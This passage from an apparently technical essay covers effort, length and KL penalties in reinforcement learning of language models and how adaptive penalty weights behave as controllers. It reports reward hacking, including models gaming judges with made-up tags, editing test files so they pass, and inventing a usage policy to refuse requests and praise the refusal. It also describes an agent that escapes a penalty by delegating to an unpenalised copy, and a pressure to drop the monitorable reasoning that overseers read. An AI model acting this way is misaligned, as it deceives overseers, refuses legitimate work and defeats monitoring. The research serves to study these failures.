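where C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, n is the number of tokens, and α is the penalty weight. The best policy is to keep reasoning as long as the next token raises the chance of a correct answer by more than α.

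This can have a bad effect on hard questions. Suppose the chance of a correct answer after n tokens is 1 − exp(−n/τ), with τ equal to 500 for an easy question and 3,000 for a hard one. Setting the derivative of the expected reward to zero gives n = τ ln(1/(ατ)) and an accuracy of 1 − ατ:

| Penalty per 1,000 tokens | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 2,100 tokens, 98.5% correct | 7,220 tokens, 91% correct |
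| 0.1 | 1,500 tokens, 95% correct | 3,610 tokens, 70% correct |
| 0.3 | 950 tokens, 85% correct | 320 tokens, 10% correct |

At the highest penalty, the model uses three times as many tokens on the easy question as on the hard one. At a slightly higher penalty of 0.33, it would not attempt the hard question. An average over both kinds of question would show a large drop in token use but hide that the accuracy was lost on the hard ones.

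Daman Arora and Andrea Zanette reduced this problem in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) by penalising length only in correct answers and comparing it with the length of other correct answers to the same question. Penalising only correct answers helps on its own in the example above. With the penalty at 0.3, the model would spend about 1,460 tokens on the hard question and get it right 38% of the time.

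*ThinkPrune* (2025), by Bairu Hou and colleagues, instead sets a token limit that tightens in stages during training. An answer that exceeds the limit receives no reward. On problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, this halved the length of a small model's reasoning while its performance fell by only 2%. The staged tightening resembles the gradual increase of α in the walking study, since in both cases the agent first learns to do the task and then learns to do it efficiently.

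Penalties on tool calls need similar care, because an agent can avoid every call by guessing. Hongru Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore multiplied the reward for a correct answer by a score that falls as the number of calls rises above the fewest known to be enough, so a wrong answer earns nothing, however few calls the agent made. Their models cut tool calls by up to about 70% at similar accuracy, which suggests that many of the original calls were unnecessary. However, this method can still discourage an agent from checking its work. If an agent looks up a customer's record to confirm an answer that is already right, the call adds nothing to the reward, and the agent learns to skip it to avoid the penalty.

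The same concern applies to the written reasoning, which developers read for signs that a model is cheating or planning something harmful. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. They compared models and amounts of reasoning and did not test length penalties, but the finding suggests that such penalties could make monitoring harder. A sentence in which a model states why it is taking a shortcut uses as many tokens as a line of calculation and usually does less to raise the score, so a length penalty creates pressure to remove it during training. Figures for tokens saved and accuracy lost would not reveal the change. Developers who add a length penalty should measure how much a monitor catches before adding it and again at each penalty weight.

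### Penalties on time and thinking

Some writers on AI safety have proposed such penalties for a different purpose, to make a powerful agent less thorough in pursuing a flawed goal. *Laziness in AI*, a short post, suggests penalising an AI for working above some threshold within the next hour. Half of its score would depend on staying below the threshold in the first hour, a quarter on doing so in the second, and so on. The post's reasoning is that lazy people often answer questions helpfully and never try to take over the world.

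One reader proposed measuring effort in joules. An AI that wants to see people smile would speak kindly to them rather than wire up their facial muscles, which would take far more energy. But energy is a poor general measure of harm, since sending a fraudulent email takes less energy than sweeping a floor. The reader also suggested penalising the computation used for planning, which would favour simple plans that people can understand.

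*Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* develops the idea of a penalty on planning with a small model. An agent draws plans at random, and each plan has a value spread evenly between 0 and 1. Every draw costs c, and the agent can stop at any time and use the best plan so far. If that plan is worth m, another draw beats it with probability 1 − m, by (1 − m)/2 on average, so the expected gain is (1 − m)²/2. The agent should stop once this is less than c, which happens when

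m > 1 − √(2c).

With c at 0.02, the agent accepts any plan worth more than 0.8 and needs five draws on average. With c at 0.0002, it accepts only plans worth more than 0.98 and needs 50. At 0.5 or above, it isn't worth drawing even once. The agent behaves like a satisficer but is still maximising its total score. This is attractive because it gives the agent no reason to turn itself into a maximiser, as Armstrong's satisficer might. But a small charge for thinking is a weak restraint, since dividing c by 100 makes the agent search ten times as long.

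A reader of the essay objected that the agent could build a copy of itself without the penalty and let the copy do the thinking. The essay already argued that even a badly specified penalty makes the agent take the first plan that is good enough, and if few such plans involve delegation, the agent will probably choose one that doesn't. But this argument covers only one decision. If the chance of picking a delegating plan were one in a thousand each time, the agent would have a more than 99% chance of escaping the penalty within 5,000 decisions. The essay acknowledges that the probability tends to 1, and adds that a partial escape would make the agent search harder, which makes a further escape more likely. The agent's behaviour could therefore switch from mild to extreme without much warning.

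The walkers with locked knees are a physical example of the same objection. They moved effort to a part of the body that the penalty did not cover, without foresight or a plan to deceive anyone. A language model might move effort to a tool, a second agent or computation inside the network that never appears as text. Developers sometimes want this, as when a model uses a calculator instead of doing long division in words. But they can't tell from a penalty on one kind of effort whether total effort fell.

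### Letting the penalty weight adjust itself

All these penalties need a weight. An LQR designer can try a new weight and recalculate the gains in a moment, but trying one on a learning agent may require a whole training run. Developers therefore often choose a target, such as a maximum average for the penalized quantity, and let an algorithm find the weight.

The standard method comes from constrained optimisation. To maximise reward while keeping an average cost C at or below a budget d, the agent maximises reward minus λ times the cost. The penalty weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, changes after every batch of experience:

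λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d)),

where η is a step size. The weight rises while the agent is over budget and falls while it is under. Li and van Kampen (2025), in *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control*, use a multiplier for the rate penalty of a flight controller that keeps learning in the air. The budget is the change in command that the hardware can follow, a number that an engineer can look up.

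Apart from its lower limit of zero, λ is a running total of the error C − d. The update is therefore an integral controller whose output is a penalty weight and whose plant is a learning agent. Like other integral controllers, it can wind up. Suppose a λ of 2 is enough to keep the agent within budget, but the agent learns slowly and exceeds the budget by 1 for 200 updates. With η at 0.05, λ reaches 10. If the agent then settles at 0.2 below the budget, λ takes 800 updates to fall back to 2, and during that time the agent is more cautious than the budget requires.

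Daniel Ziegler and colleagues used a related rule in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early study of training language models on human judgements. They adjusted the weight β of their KL penalty to keep the divergence from the original model near a target:

β ← β(1 + 0.1e),

where e is the relative error, (KL − target)/target, clipped to between −0.2 and 0.2. They called this a proportional controller in log space. But each update multiplies the previous β, so the logarithm of β is a running total of past errors, and the rule acts as an integral controller.

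At the start of training the model is identical to the reference, so the divergence is zero and e is −0.2 whatever β is. Each update then cuts β by 2%. If the model takes 100 updates to approach the target, β falls to 13% of its starting value. If the divergence then overshoots, β can rise by at most 2% per update, so it needs about another 100 updates to recover. During that time the penalty is weaker than its designers chose, which resembles ordinary windup. A model that reaches its target in ten updates would hardly be affected, because β would fall by only 18%.

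Integral action can also make the cost oscillate around its budget. Let c be the amount by which the agent is over budget, and suppose the agent learns to cut its costs at a rate proportional to how far λ exceeds some level λ*:

dλ/dt = ηc and dc/dt = −g(λ − λ*).

Together these give d²c/dt² = −gηc, the equation of a weight on a spring without friction, so the cost swings above and below the budget for ever. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020), Adam Stooke, Joshua Achiam and Pieter Abbeel recognised that the usual multiplier is an integral controller and added proportional and derivative terms to make it a PID controller. The proportional term, K·c, adds −gK·dc/dt to the spring equation, which acts as friction and makes the swings die out. The derivative term raises the multiplier when costs are climbing, even before they reach the budget.

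The rule for α in the walking study also accumulates, because it adds a fixed step while the body walks well and subtracts the same step when it doesn't. The step shrinks each time performance recovers, which should calm the oscillation. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) compared this rule with a method that does not adapt its weights. The alternative gives the agent less credit for present and future rewards whenever it exceeds a limit on speed, force or muscle use, and phases this in on a fixed schedule over the first 5 million training steps. The adaptive rule oscillated more during training. Both methods eventually produced about equally human gaits on the 90-muscle body, but the adaptive rule took 90 million steps to reach its best result, compared with 21 million for the alternative.

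Milosevic and colleagues attribute the smoother training partly to the fixed weights. That is plausible, but the two methods also differ in how they use the limits, and there were only three runs of each. Someone also had to set the alternative's limits for each body in advance, which moved some of the tuning from the weight to the limits.

### Anti-windup for a penalty weight

Hou, Chen and Rui (2026), in *BCPPO*, took the next step from the control engineer's manual and gave a PID multiplier an anti-windup rule. Their agents had to complete simulated navigation and running tasks while keeping an average cost within a budget. The cost was itself an effort penalty, a small multiple of the squared action, plus a jump of 5 or 10 points whenever the agent's observations became unusually large. After each batch, with e as the average cost minus the budget, the multiplier becomes

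λ + 0.2e + 0.02I + 0.05(e − e_prev),

clipped to between 0 and 50. Here I is the sum of all the errors so far, and e_prev is the previous error.

Each update adds its terms to the old λ, so they accumulate. The term with the proportional gain, 0.2e, therefore acts as an integral term, and the term with I accumulates the error twice, which makes windup worse. Suppose an agent stays 0.5 below its budget for 100 updates. The multiplier is at its lower limit of zero, but I falls to −50. If the agent then goes 0.5 over budget, I has to climb back to −5 before the multiplier can rise, so the penalty stays at zero for 90 updates. With 1,024 steps per update, one of the settings that Hou and colleagues used, that is 9% of a million-step training run.

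The anti-windup rule leaves I unchanged whenever the multiplier is at a limit and the error would push it further past that limit. In the example, I stays at zero, so the multiplier rises at the first update over budget. The rule is simpler than back-calculation and serves the same purpose.

Hou and colleagues prove that the stored total cannot grow while the multiplier is at its limit and the error would push it further past that limit. This follows almost directly from the rule. They acknowledge that they do not prove that the multiplier settles, that the agent's learning converges or that the cost stays within budget. Anti-windup schemes for ordinary actuators have stronger theory because engineers can write equations for the plant, the system being controlled. Here the plant is a neural network that is still being trained, and nobody has a reliable model of how it responds to a change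 in λ.

Their experiments weakly support the rule. When they switched it off, average costs in the worst test episode rose on all three tasks they tried. The largest rise was from 0.41 to 0.67, on a navigation task with a budget of 0.65. Each figure averages five training runs, which varied so much that Hou and colleagues do not claim a significant difference. Anti-windup takes only a line or two of code, though, so weak evidence may be enough to justify it.

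Even a well-behaved multiplier enforces only the budget it is given. It controls an average, so an agent can stay within budget while an occasional episode goes badly wrong. In 18 of the 175 final policies that Hou and colleagues trained with various methods, the average cost met the budget but the worst test episode exceeded it.

### Why clipping an update does not limit an action

Most of these agents learned with PPO, which John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2017. PPO contains a clipping formula, and it is easy to mistake this for an actuator limit. For each action in a batch of experience, let ρ be its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and let A be the estimate of how much better than average the action turned out. PPO maximises the average of

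min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ),

with ε often set to 0.2. Once a good action has become 20% more likely, making it still more likely no longer improves this expression. The formula removes the incentive for a larger change but does not forbid one, and changes that improve other actions may carry the probability further.

Each update also replaces the old policy in the formula with the new one, and the next allowed change is measured from there. An action that starts with a probability of 1% can become a fifth more likely at every update and pass 95% after 25 updates. Training runs often have hundreds of updates, so clipping places practically no limit on where the policy ends up.

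PPO's clipping is closer to a rate limit, but it limits learning instead of the plant. The limiter on the hotel valves in Ali and colleagues' study acts at every step while the controller runs, but PPO's clipping stops when training ends. A policy that has learned over many small updates to swing a motor from one extreme to the other will then do so at full speed. Mysore and colleagues saw this when they trained drone controllers with PPO on tracking error alone. PPO clipped every update, yet the motor commands were still large and oscillating. MPO, one of the algorithms that Seyde and colleagues tested, limits the KL divergence of each update from the previous policy, and its agents also learned to choose extreme actions.

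Schumacher and colleagues limited the action itself. They clipped every muscle signal to at most half its maximum, a limit that training could not override. A KL penalty with a fixed reference policy is somewhere in between. It allows any action the reference policy might take, but because the reference doesn't move, small departures add up and the agent continues to be penalized for the total.

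## KL penalties in language model training: what experiments found, from 2019

Developers have used a KL penalty almost since they began training language models on human judgements. Most kept it for several years, but some had dropped it by 2025. In experiments that measured its effect on the true objective, the penalty helped less than its designers had hoped, although in some settings training collapses without it.

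### Why developers adopted the penalty

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to summarise articles and to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. People picked the best of four texts, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to increase GPT-2's score from the reward model minus a KL penalty, with the original GPT-2 as the reference policy.

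"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" (2019) gives three reasons for the KL penalty. The penalty keeps the model's output varied, and it keeps that output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most reliable. The third reason applies only to the style tasks. People judged the style of a continuation, so the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic, which made it part of the goal. In those tasks, a larger divergence from the original model brought higher scores but less natural text.

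The first reason for a penalty would hold even if the reward were perfect. Without a penalty, the best policy gives the highest-scoring reply every time, so everyone who asked for a poem about the sea would get the same poem. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) argues that the penalty prevents this collapse, and treats penalised training as Bayesian inference. The reference policy is the prior belief about what a good reply looks like, the reward is the evidence, and the reweighted policy from KL control is the updated belief.

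Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same KL penalty weight β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences from the original model, so they sometimes let the weight adapt during training.

### Gold and proxy rewards

Measuring overoptimization requires the true score at every stage of training, and paying people to supply it is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models on those labels. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

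They optimised using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, which draws n replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n does not change the model's weights, and its KL divergence from the reference is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 nats when n is 1,000.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. The gain in gold score followed

d(a − c·d) for best-of-n, and d(a − c·ln d) for reinforcement learning,

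where a and c are constants that depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula from data up to 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 10 nats, which required 60,000 samples. Both curves rise, peak and fall. According to the formulas, the whole gain is gone at four times the peak's divergence for best-of-n, and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning, whatever a and c are.

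Random errors in the proxy would not explain the fall in gold score. If the proxy score equalled the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, a higher proxy score would always mean a higher gold score. The gold score would rise half as much as the proxy score if the noise and the gold score had equal variances. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from replies unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy trained on examples in which longer answers were better might keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

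Most of the experiments in "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (Gao et al., 2022) used no KL penalty. When the penalty was added and its weight varied, the gold score, which stood in for human judgment, depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. The penalty therefore acted like stopping training early. At a given divergence, penalised models had a higher proxy score, from the reward model they were trained on, but the same gold score as unpenalised models.

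Gao and colleagues warned that this result might be sensitive to their training settings. PPO also discourages large changes in each update, and they could not explain why that seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty. Even if the penalty is only a way of stopping early, it could still be useful to developers who have no gold model and so can't tell where the peak is, although they also can't tell which penalty weight would stop the model there.

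Some later methods train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve used for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting for length did not fix the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

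### How much divergence the data supports

The square root in these curves follows from a result about KL control, that no policy's reward minus its penalty can exceed β ln Z. Suppose that true rewards under the reference policy follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Then β ln Z is the average reward plus σ²/(2β), so a policy with a KL divergence of K can gain at most

βK + σ²/(2β).

This bound holds for every β and is lowest at β = σ/√(2K), where it equals σ√(2K). A budget of 2 nats therefore allows a gain of at most two standard deviations, and a budget of 8 nats allows at most four.

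*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) added a second limit, set by the amount of preference data. If people compare M pairs of replies, and a fraction p of all replies is relevant to any one prompt, the gain in the paper's model is also at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)). The comparisons cover at most 2M replies, and the policy has no information about the rest. Once K exceeds ln(1 + 2pM), moving the policy further doesn't raise the upper bound on the gain, and it risks overoptimization.

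When p is 1, its most favourable value, 3,000 comparisons support a budget of 8.7 nats and 300,000 support 13.3. A hundred times as much data raises the maximum gain by only about a quarter. Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

But a developer can't simply set the KL budget to 13 nats. Nobody knows p for real prompts. The test also used best-of-n sampling and direct reweighting of the reference policy, while Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more divergence for the same gain. Some changes to a policy raise the divergence without affecting either score, and a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a lot.

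### Why reasoning models dropped it

Reasoning models do much of their training on tasks that a program can check, such as maths problems with known solutions. This weakens the case for a KL penalty, because a rule that compares the final answer with the correct one stays just as accurate when the reasoning is unfamiliar, and because developers want the model to move a long way from where it started.

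The developers of GLM-4.5, a Chinese model, and Olmo, from the Allen Institute for AI, left the KL penalty out of such training, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026). The developers of Kimi, another Chinese model, kept it for stability.

The same paper compares the two choices on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. One reward was a rule that checked the answer and its format. The other was the verdict of a small language model, which saw the correct answer and scored each reply from 1 to 5. These are the true accuracies for models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters:

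| Training | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |

When a rule-based program checked the answers, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points and barely affected the larger model's. When another model judged the answers, training without a penalty ruined the larger model. Models learned to exploit the judge by adding extra brackets and made-up HTML tags. Leaving out the penalty therefore looks reasonable when a reliable program checks the answers, but risky when another model does.

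### Hacking in spite of the penalty

The penalty has failed to stop policies from hacking other judges. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B against a 14-billion-parameter judge that scored replies from 0 to 9. A much larger model served as the gold judge. Every policy hacked the smaller judge in much the same way, whether trained with a KL weight of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1 or with no penalty.

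Even the largest of these weights is fairly small. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares several replies to the same prompt and divides their differences in score by the standard deviation. At a weight of 0.1, a score one standard deviation above average can therefore offset the penalty on roughly 10 nats of divergence, enough for the model to always give a reply that it used to give once in 22,000 attempts. At 0.001, the same score can offset the penalty on 1,000 nats. The sweep is good evidence that weights in this range don't stop the hacking, but a much larger weight might have, though it would probably also have prevented much of the learning.

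Liu and colleagues also found that a policy can learn to exploit a gold judge. When they trained the policy against a judge that reasons before scoring, its gold scores rose, but it had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and then praise its own refusal. With a different judge, it also scored 89.6% on the creative writing part of a popular benchmark, ahead of Gemini 2.5. A rising gold score is therefore weaker evidence of real improvement than it seems. These runs had no KL penalty. A penalty ought to discourage this sort of hack most, because the original model would hardly ever write such a reply, and it would be worth testing whether it does.

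A program that scores answers is no safer than a judge if the agent can tamper with it. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a model had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target. The model returned one file with its solution and another with the test, and it could pass by changing the test. The rate of hacking ended above 96% at each of the KL weights 0, 0.001 and 0.01.

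Their own method reduced it to 1% and raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%. The method trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell the model's solutions from demonstrations, and multiplies the reward for passing by the discriminator's probability that the solution is a demonstration. If 10% of demonstrations and 96% of the model's solutions contained a hack, an ideal discriminator that used only this feature would give a hacked solution a probability of 0.10/(0.10 + 0.96), or 9%, and one without a hack 96%. Hacking still broke out around step 30 of training but then died down, presumably because the discriminator had learned to detect it.

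The method is meant for human demonstrations, but in this task the demonstrations came from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, and a tenth of them contained hacks. Unlike the KL penalty, the method needs demonstrations that mostly show the intended behaviour. It also included a KL penalty, with a weight of 0.001.

Damani and colleagues say the penalty failed because it works token by token. A hacked solution reuses most of the tokens and patterns of an honest one, so its divergence is small. The model probably also produced the hack sometimes before the penalty applied, since it had first learned by imitating the demonstrations. If it began by hacking a tenth of the time, switching to hacking every time adds only ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, to the divergence. At a penalty weight of 0.01, that subtracts 0.023 points, compared with a reward of 1 for passing.

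### When the reference is worse than training

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty would still predict much less hacking than actual training produced. It multiplies the probability of every passing solution by the same factor, so the ratio of honest to hacked solutions stays the same as in the starting model. If the starting model solves a puzzle honestly 20% of the time, hacks it 10% of the time and otherwise fails, the best policy under a light penalty would solve it honestly two thirds of the time and hack it one third of the time.

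Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) offer a possible reason in *Wrong the Same Way*. A network uses the same weights for every problem. If a wrong answer earns a reward on one problem, training makes it more likely on others as well. If the checker rejects it on those others, training makes it less likely on all of them, including the first. They tested this on a tiny network of about 100,000 parameters that learned 64 single-digit multiplications. The checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer for each problem.

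When each wrong answer passed on only one problem, training without a penalty reduced the proportion of rewarded answers that were wrong from about 13% to 2.5%, and accuracy reached 0.978. With a KL weight of 0.3, that proportion stayed at its original level and accuracy reached only 0.821. The penalty preserved errors from the reference policy that training would otherwise have removed.

When the same wrong answer passed on all 64 problems, GRPO raised the proportion to about 79%. The reference policy was better than the trained one in this case, so there was reason to preserve it with a strong penalty. Altering a test file also works on every problem, and Li and colleagues hypothesize that such shared exploits explain why some studies find that training amplifies hacking while others do not. Their network is far too small for the numbers to carry over to a language model, but the experiment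 shows that a heavier penalty can reduce true accuracy even when the reward is faulty.

### Moving the reference

A fixed reference policy hinders training more as the model improves. Developers can reset the reference by periodically replacing it with a copy of the current model. This returns the divergence to zero, so the model can keep changing. The KL penalty then restrains the model only between resets, much as PPO's clipping restrains each update.

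In theory, resets only weaken the penalty. Each round multiplies the probability of a reply by exp(reward/β), so four complete rounds at β = 2 produce the same policy as one round at β = 0.5. In the earlier example with a dull, a helpful and a flattering reply, this weakening would lower the average true reward from 0.40 to 0.28.

Ackermann and colleagues found that resets helped when they trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They measured how often a gold model rated the trained model's summary above a human one. For a model with 1 billion parameters, resets raised this rate from 62% to 78%, and no weight on an ordinary KL penalty did as well. Three of the four models they tried improved with resets, and the fourth stayed about the same.

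Their explanation is that the theory leaves out the path training takes. Early in each round, the reward climbs quickly and the gradient, which measures how steeply the reward changes with the model's weights, is large. If training continues after the reward levels off, the gradient shrinks and the reward model becomes more accurate on the model's current replies, so the next round starts from a point where the reward is more reliable.

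Collecting new preference data addresses the unreliable reward more directly. Ziegler and colleagues retrained their reward model on fresh human choices during training, and people preferred the resulting summaries of Reddit posts 71% of the time. Gao and colleagues estimated from their curve that if k retrained reward models each cover an equal part of the distance d, the final gold score rises by c·d·ln k, provided that a and c stay the same and the distances can be added together. The drawback is that people must keep supplying judgements.

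*Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) keeps the original model as a fixed reference and weakens the penalty on tokens where that model was unsure. It multiplies the penalty on each token by the original model's certainty, raised to some power. With a power of 10, a certainty of 0.99 keeps 90% of the penalty and a certainty of 0.5 keeps 0.1%. This worked better than the standard penalty on addition problems with longer numbers than the model had learned, because the model could explore at the few tokens where it needed to. The method wouldn't help where the original model was confidently wrong.

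### Penalising steepness instead of distance

Ackermann and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with gradient regularisation, which does not measure distance. Their argument has three steps.

1. Similar replies usually have similar true quality. If two nearly identical answers differ by 0.1 in true reward and by 3 in proxy reward, people would prefer the better one about 52% of the time, while the reward model predicts 95%. A proxy that changes sharply between similar replies is therefore probably wrong there.
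2. If a model's reward depends on such sharp changes, small changes to its weights also alter the reward a lot, so it sits on a steep or narrow peak.
3. Training should therefore avoid steep places, which it can do by maximising the average reward minus γ times the squared length of the gradient, where γ is a penalty weight.

Suppose two hills are each 1 point high and γ is 0.1. The first rises over a distance of 1, so its slope is 1 and the penalty on the way up is 0.1 points. The second rises over a distance of 0.1, so its slope is 10 and the penalty is 10 points, far more than the 1 point gained by climbing it. A model that learns in small steps will climb the first and turn back from the second. On level ground this penalty is zero, however far the model has travelled. A KL penalty would treat the two hills the same if they were equally far from the reference policy.

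Computing the effect of this penalty exactly would require second derivatives for billions of weights. Ackermann and colleagues approximate it instead. Let g(φ) be the gradient at the current weights φ. They take a small trial step of size ε along the gradient, compute the gradient again, and use

[ g(φ + εg) − g(φ) ] / ε.

If the gradient has grown, the slope is getting steeper, and the update subtracts a multiple of that growth. In one experiment, this raised the time for each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds. Generating the replies took 7.4 seconds, so the whole step became only about 1% slower.

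They compared the methods on general instructions. The table shows how often a judge from OpenAI preferred the trained model's reply to a reference reply:

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

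When a language model judged the answers to the maths problems, gradient regularisation raised accuracy to 41.0% for the smaller model and 67.8% for the larger, compared with 24.2% and 55.5% for the KL penalty. It also helped with the rule-based reward, where the smaller model reached 56.2%. Without gradient regularisation, the smaller model optimised mainly for the easy points given for correct formatting and learned less maths.

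The evidence is limited. The largest model had 3 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The theory assumes actions that vary continuously, like a motor's voltage, and needs a measure of how similar two replies are, which nobody has for text. In maths, a single wrong digit can make a right answer wrong, so true quality does sometimes change sharply. The method also doesn't protect against broad errors in the reward model. If a reward model consistently prefers flattery, for instance, its scores might change only gradually around flattering replies, and gradient regularisation could even steer the model towards them. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but did not see it happen.

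### Evidence for keeping the penalty

Training with the KL penalty worked better than training without it at all three model sizes in the last table, and the penalty prevented the harm that training against a judge did to the larger maths model. It also partly achieves what Ziegler and colleagues wanted for variety and style. When Damani and colleagues trained a model to write stories, a heavier penalty kept the stories closer to human ones, but it limited the gain in quality and worked less well than their discriminator.

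*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* provides more direct evidence, because it tests whether a method that corrects the direction of training still needs the penalty. GRPO makes a reply more likely if its score is above the average of its group, and less likely if it is below. The paper's method calculates Δ, the smallest change to the reward model's final layer that would move a reply to the other side of the average. It then multiplies the reply's influence on training by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets how cautious the method is. With ε at 0.2, a reply with a Δ of 1 keeps 80% of its influence, and one with a Δ of 0.25 keeps 20%. At a Δ of 0.1 the factor is −1, so training changes the reply's likelihood in the opposite direction.

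On the Reddit summaries, with a KL weight of 0.01, the new method raised the 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 21% to 60%. At the same weight, ordinary GRPO's gold score peaked at a divergence of around 100 nats and then fell, and even its peak was below the new method's score. But at a KL weight of 0.001, the gold score collapsed with both methods. Here, choosing better directions widened the range of penalty weights that worked, but some penalty on distance was still necessary.

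Results for the ordinary KL penalty vary a lot between experiments. Ackermann and colleagues got a win rate of 62% from GRPO with a carefully tuned KL penalty, while the other study reports 21% on the same task with the same gold model and policy size. That difference is larger than most of the improvements either paper reports, so a new method's lead over the KL penalty may depend heavily on how well its developers set up the comparison.

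## What a KL penalty cannot bound: heavy tails and imperfect imitators, from 2024

The KL penalty has a mixed record in experiments, but as of 2026 it was still the most popular way to prevent overoptimization in RLHF, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Developers like it partly because a policy close to a safe reference policy ought to be fairly safe too. Since 2024, researchers have proved that this can be false if the reward contains rare, enormous errors, if the reference policy is an imperfect copy of the people it imitates, or if small changes in an agent's actions add up to a large change in the world.

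### Rare errors of enormous size

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and prove that a KL penalty can fail completely if huge errors are not rare enough.

"Rare enough" has an exact meaning here. Let F(t) be the chance that a reply from the reference policy scores above t. The scores are heavy-tailed if F(t) falls more slowly than any exponential, so that F(t) multiplied by e^(at) grows without limit for every positive a. Otherwise they are light-tailed. A bell curve and F(t) = e^(−t) are both light-tailed, while F(t) = 1/t² is heavy-tailed.

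If the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed, some policy has an average score as high as you like and a KL divergence as small as you like. To construct one, pick a threshold t and raise the chance of a score above t to c/t, keeping the relative chances of the replies on each side of t the same. The average score rises by about c or more, because each of the favoured replies scores above t. The KL divergence is roughly

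(c/t) · ln( (c/t) / F(t) ).

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the whole expression shrinks to zero as t rises. With c = 10, every row of this table adds at least 10 to the average score:

| Threshold t | New chance of a score above t | KL if F(t) = 1/t² | KL if F(t) = e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 0.60 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.082 nats | 9.9 nats |
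| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 nats | 10.0 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 nats | 10.0 nats |

In the third row, the reference policy with the heavy tail scores above 10,000 once in 100 million replies. Raising that to once in 1,000 multiplies the chance by 100,000, but the KL divergence stays small because it averages over all replies, and the other 999 in 1,000 are almost exactly as likely as before. With the exponential tail, raising the average score by 10 takes at least 7.6 nats.

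A larger penalty weight doesn't solve the problem. With β at 100, the penalty in the third row is about 1 point for a gain of at least 10, and raising the threshold shrinks the penalty further. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty also fails, because Z, the number that should make the probabilities add up to 1, is infinite for every β.

If the true reward is light-tailed, its average falls back to that of the reference policy as the KL divergence shrinks. So "catastrophic" here means that training achieves nothing, not necessarily that the model does harm. But by the same arithmetic, if the harm done by the reference policy's actions is heavy-tailed, average harm can increase greatly even when the KL divergence is tiny. A quantilizer would do better in the example, because its limit applies to each reply separately.

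### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

This proof depends on the heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues proved the opposite result for cases where the error and the true reward are both light-tailed and independent of each other. In those cases, the best policy's true reward rises without limit as β falls towards zero, provided that the true reward has no upper limit.

They tested two open reward models, a smaller one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. On 30,000 random token sequences, the smaller model's scores looked light-tailed and Starling's were ambiguous. On 16,000 replies from an ordinary chat model, Starling's scores roughly followed a bell curve. They also searched for token sequences that Starling would score unusually highly. The best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less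 than 0.03.

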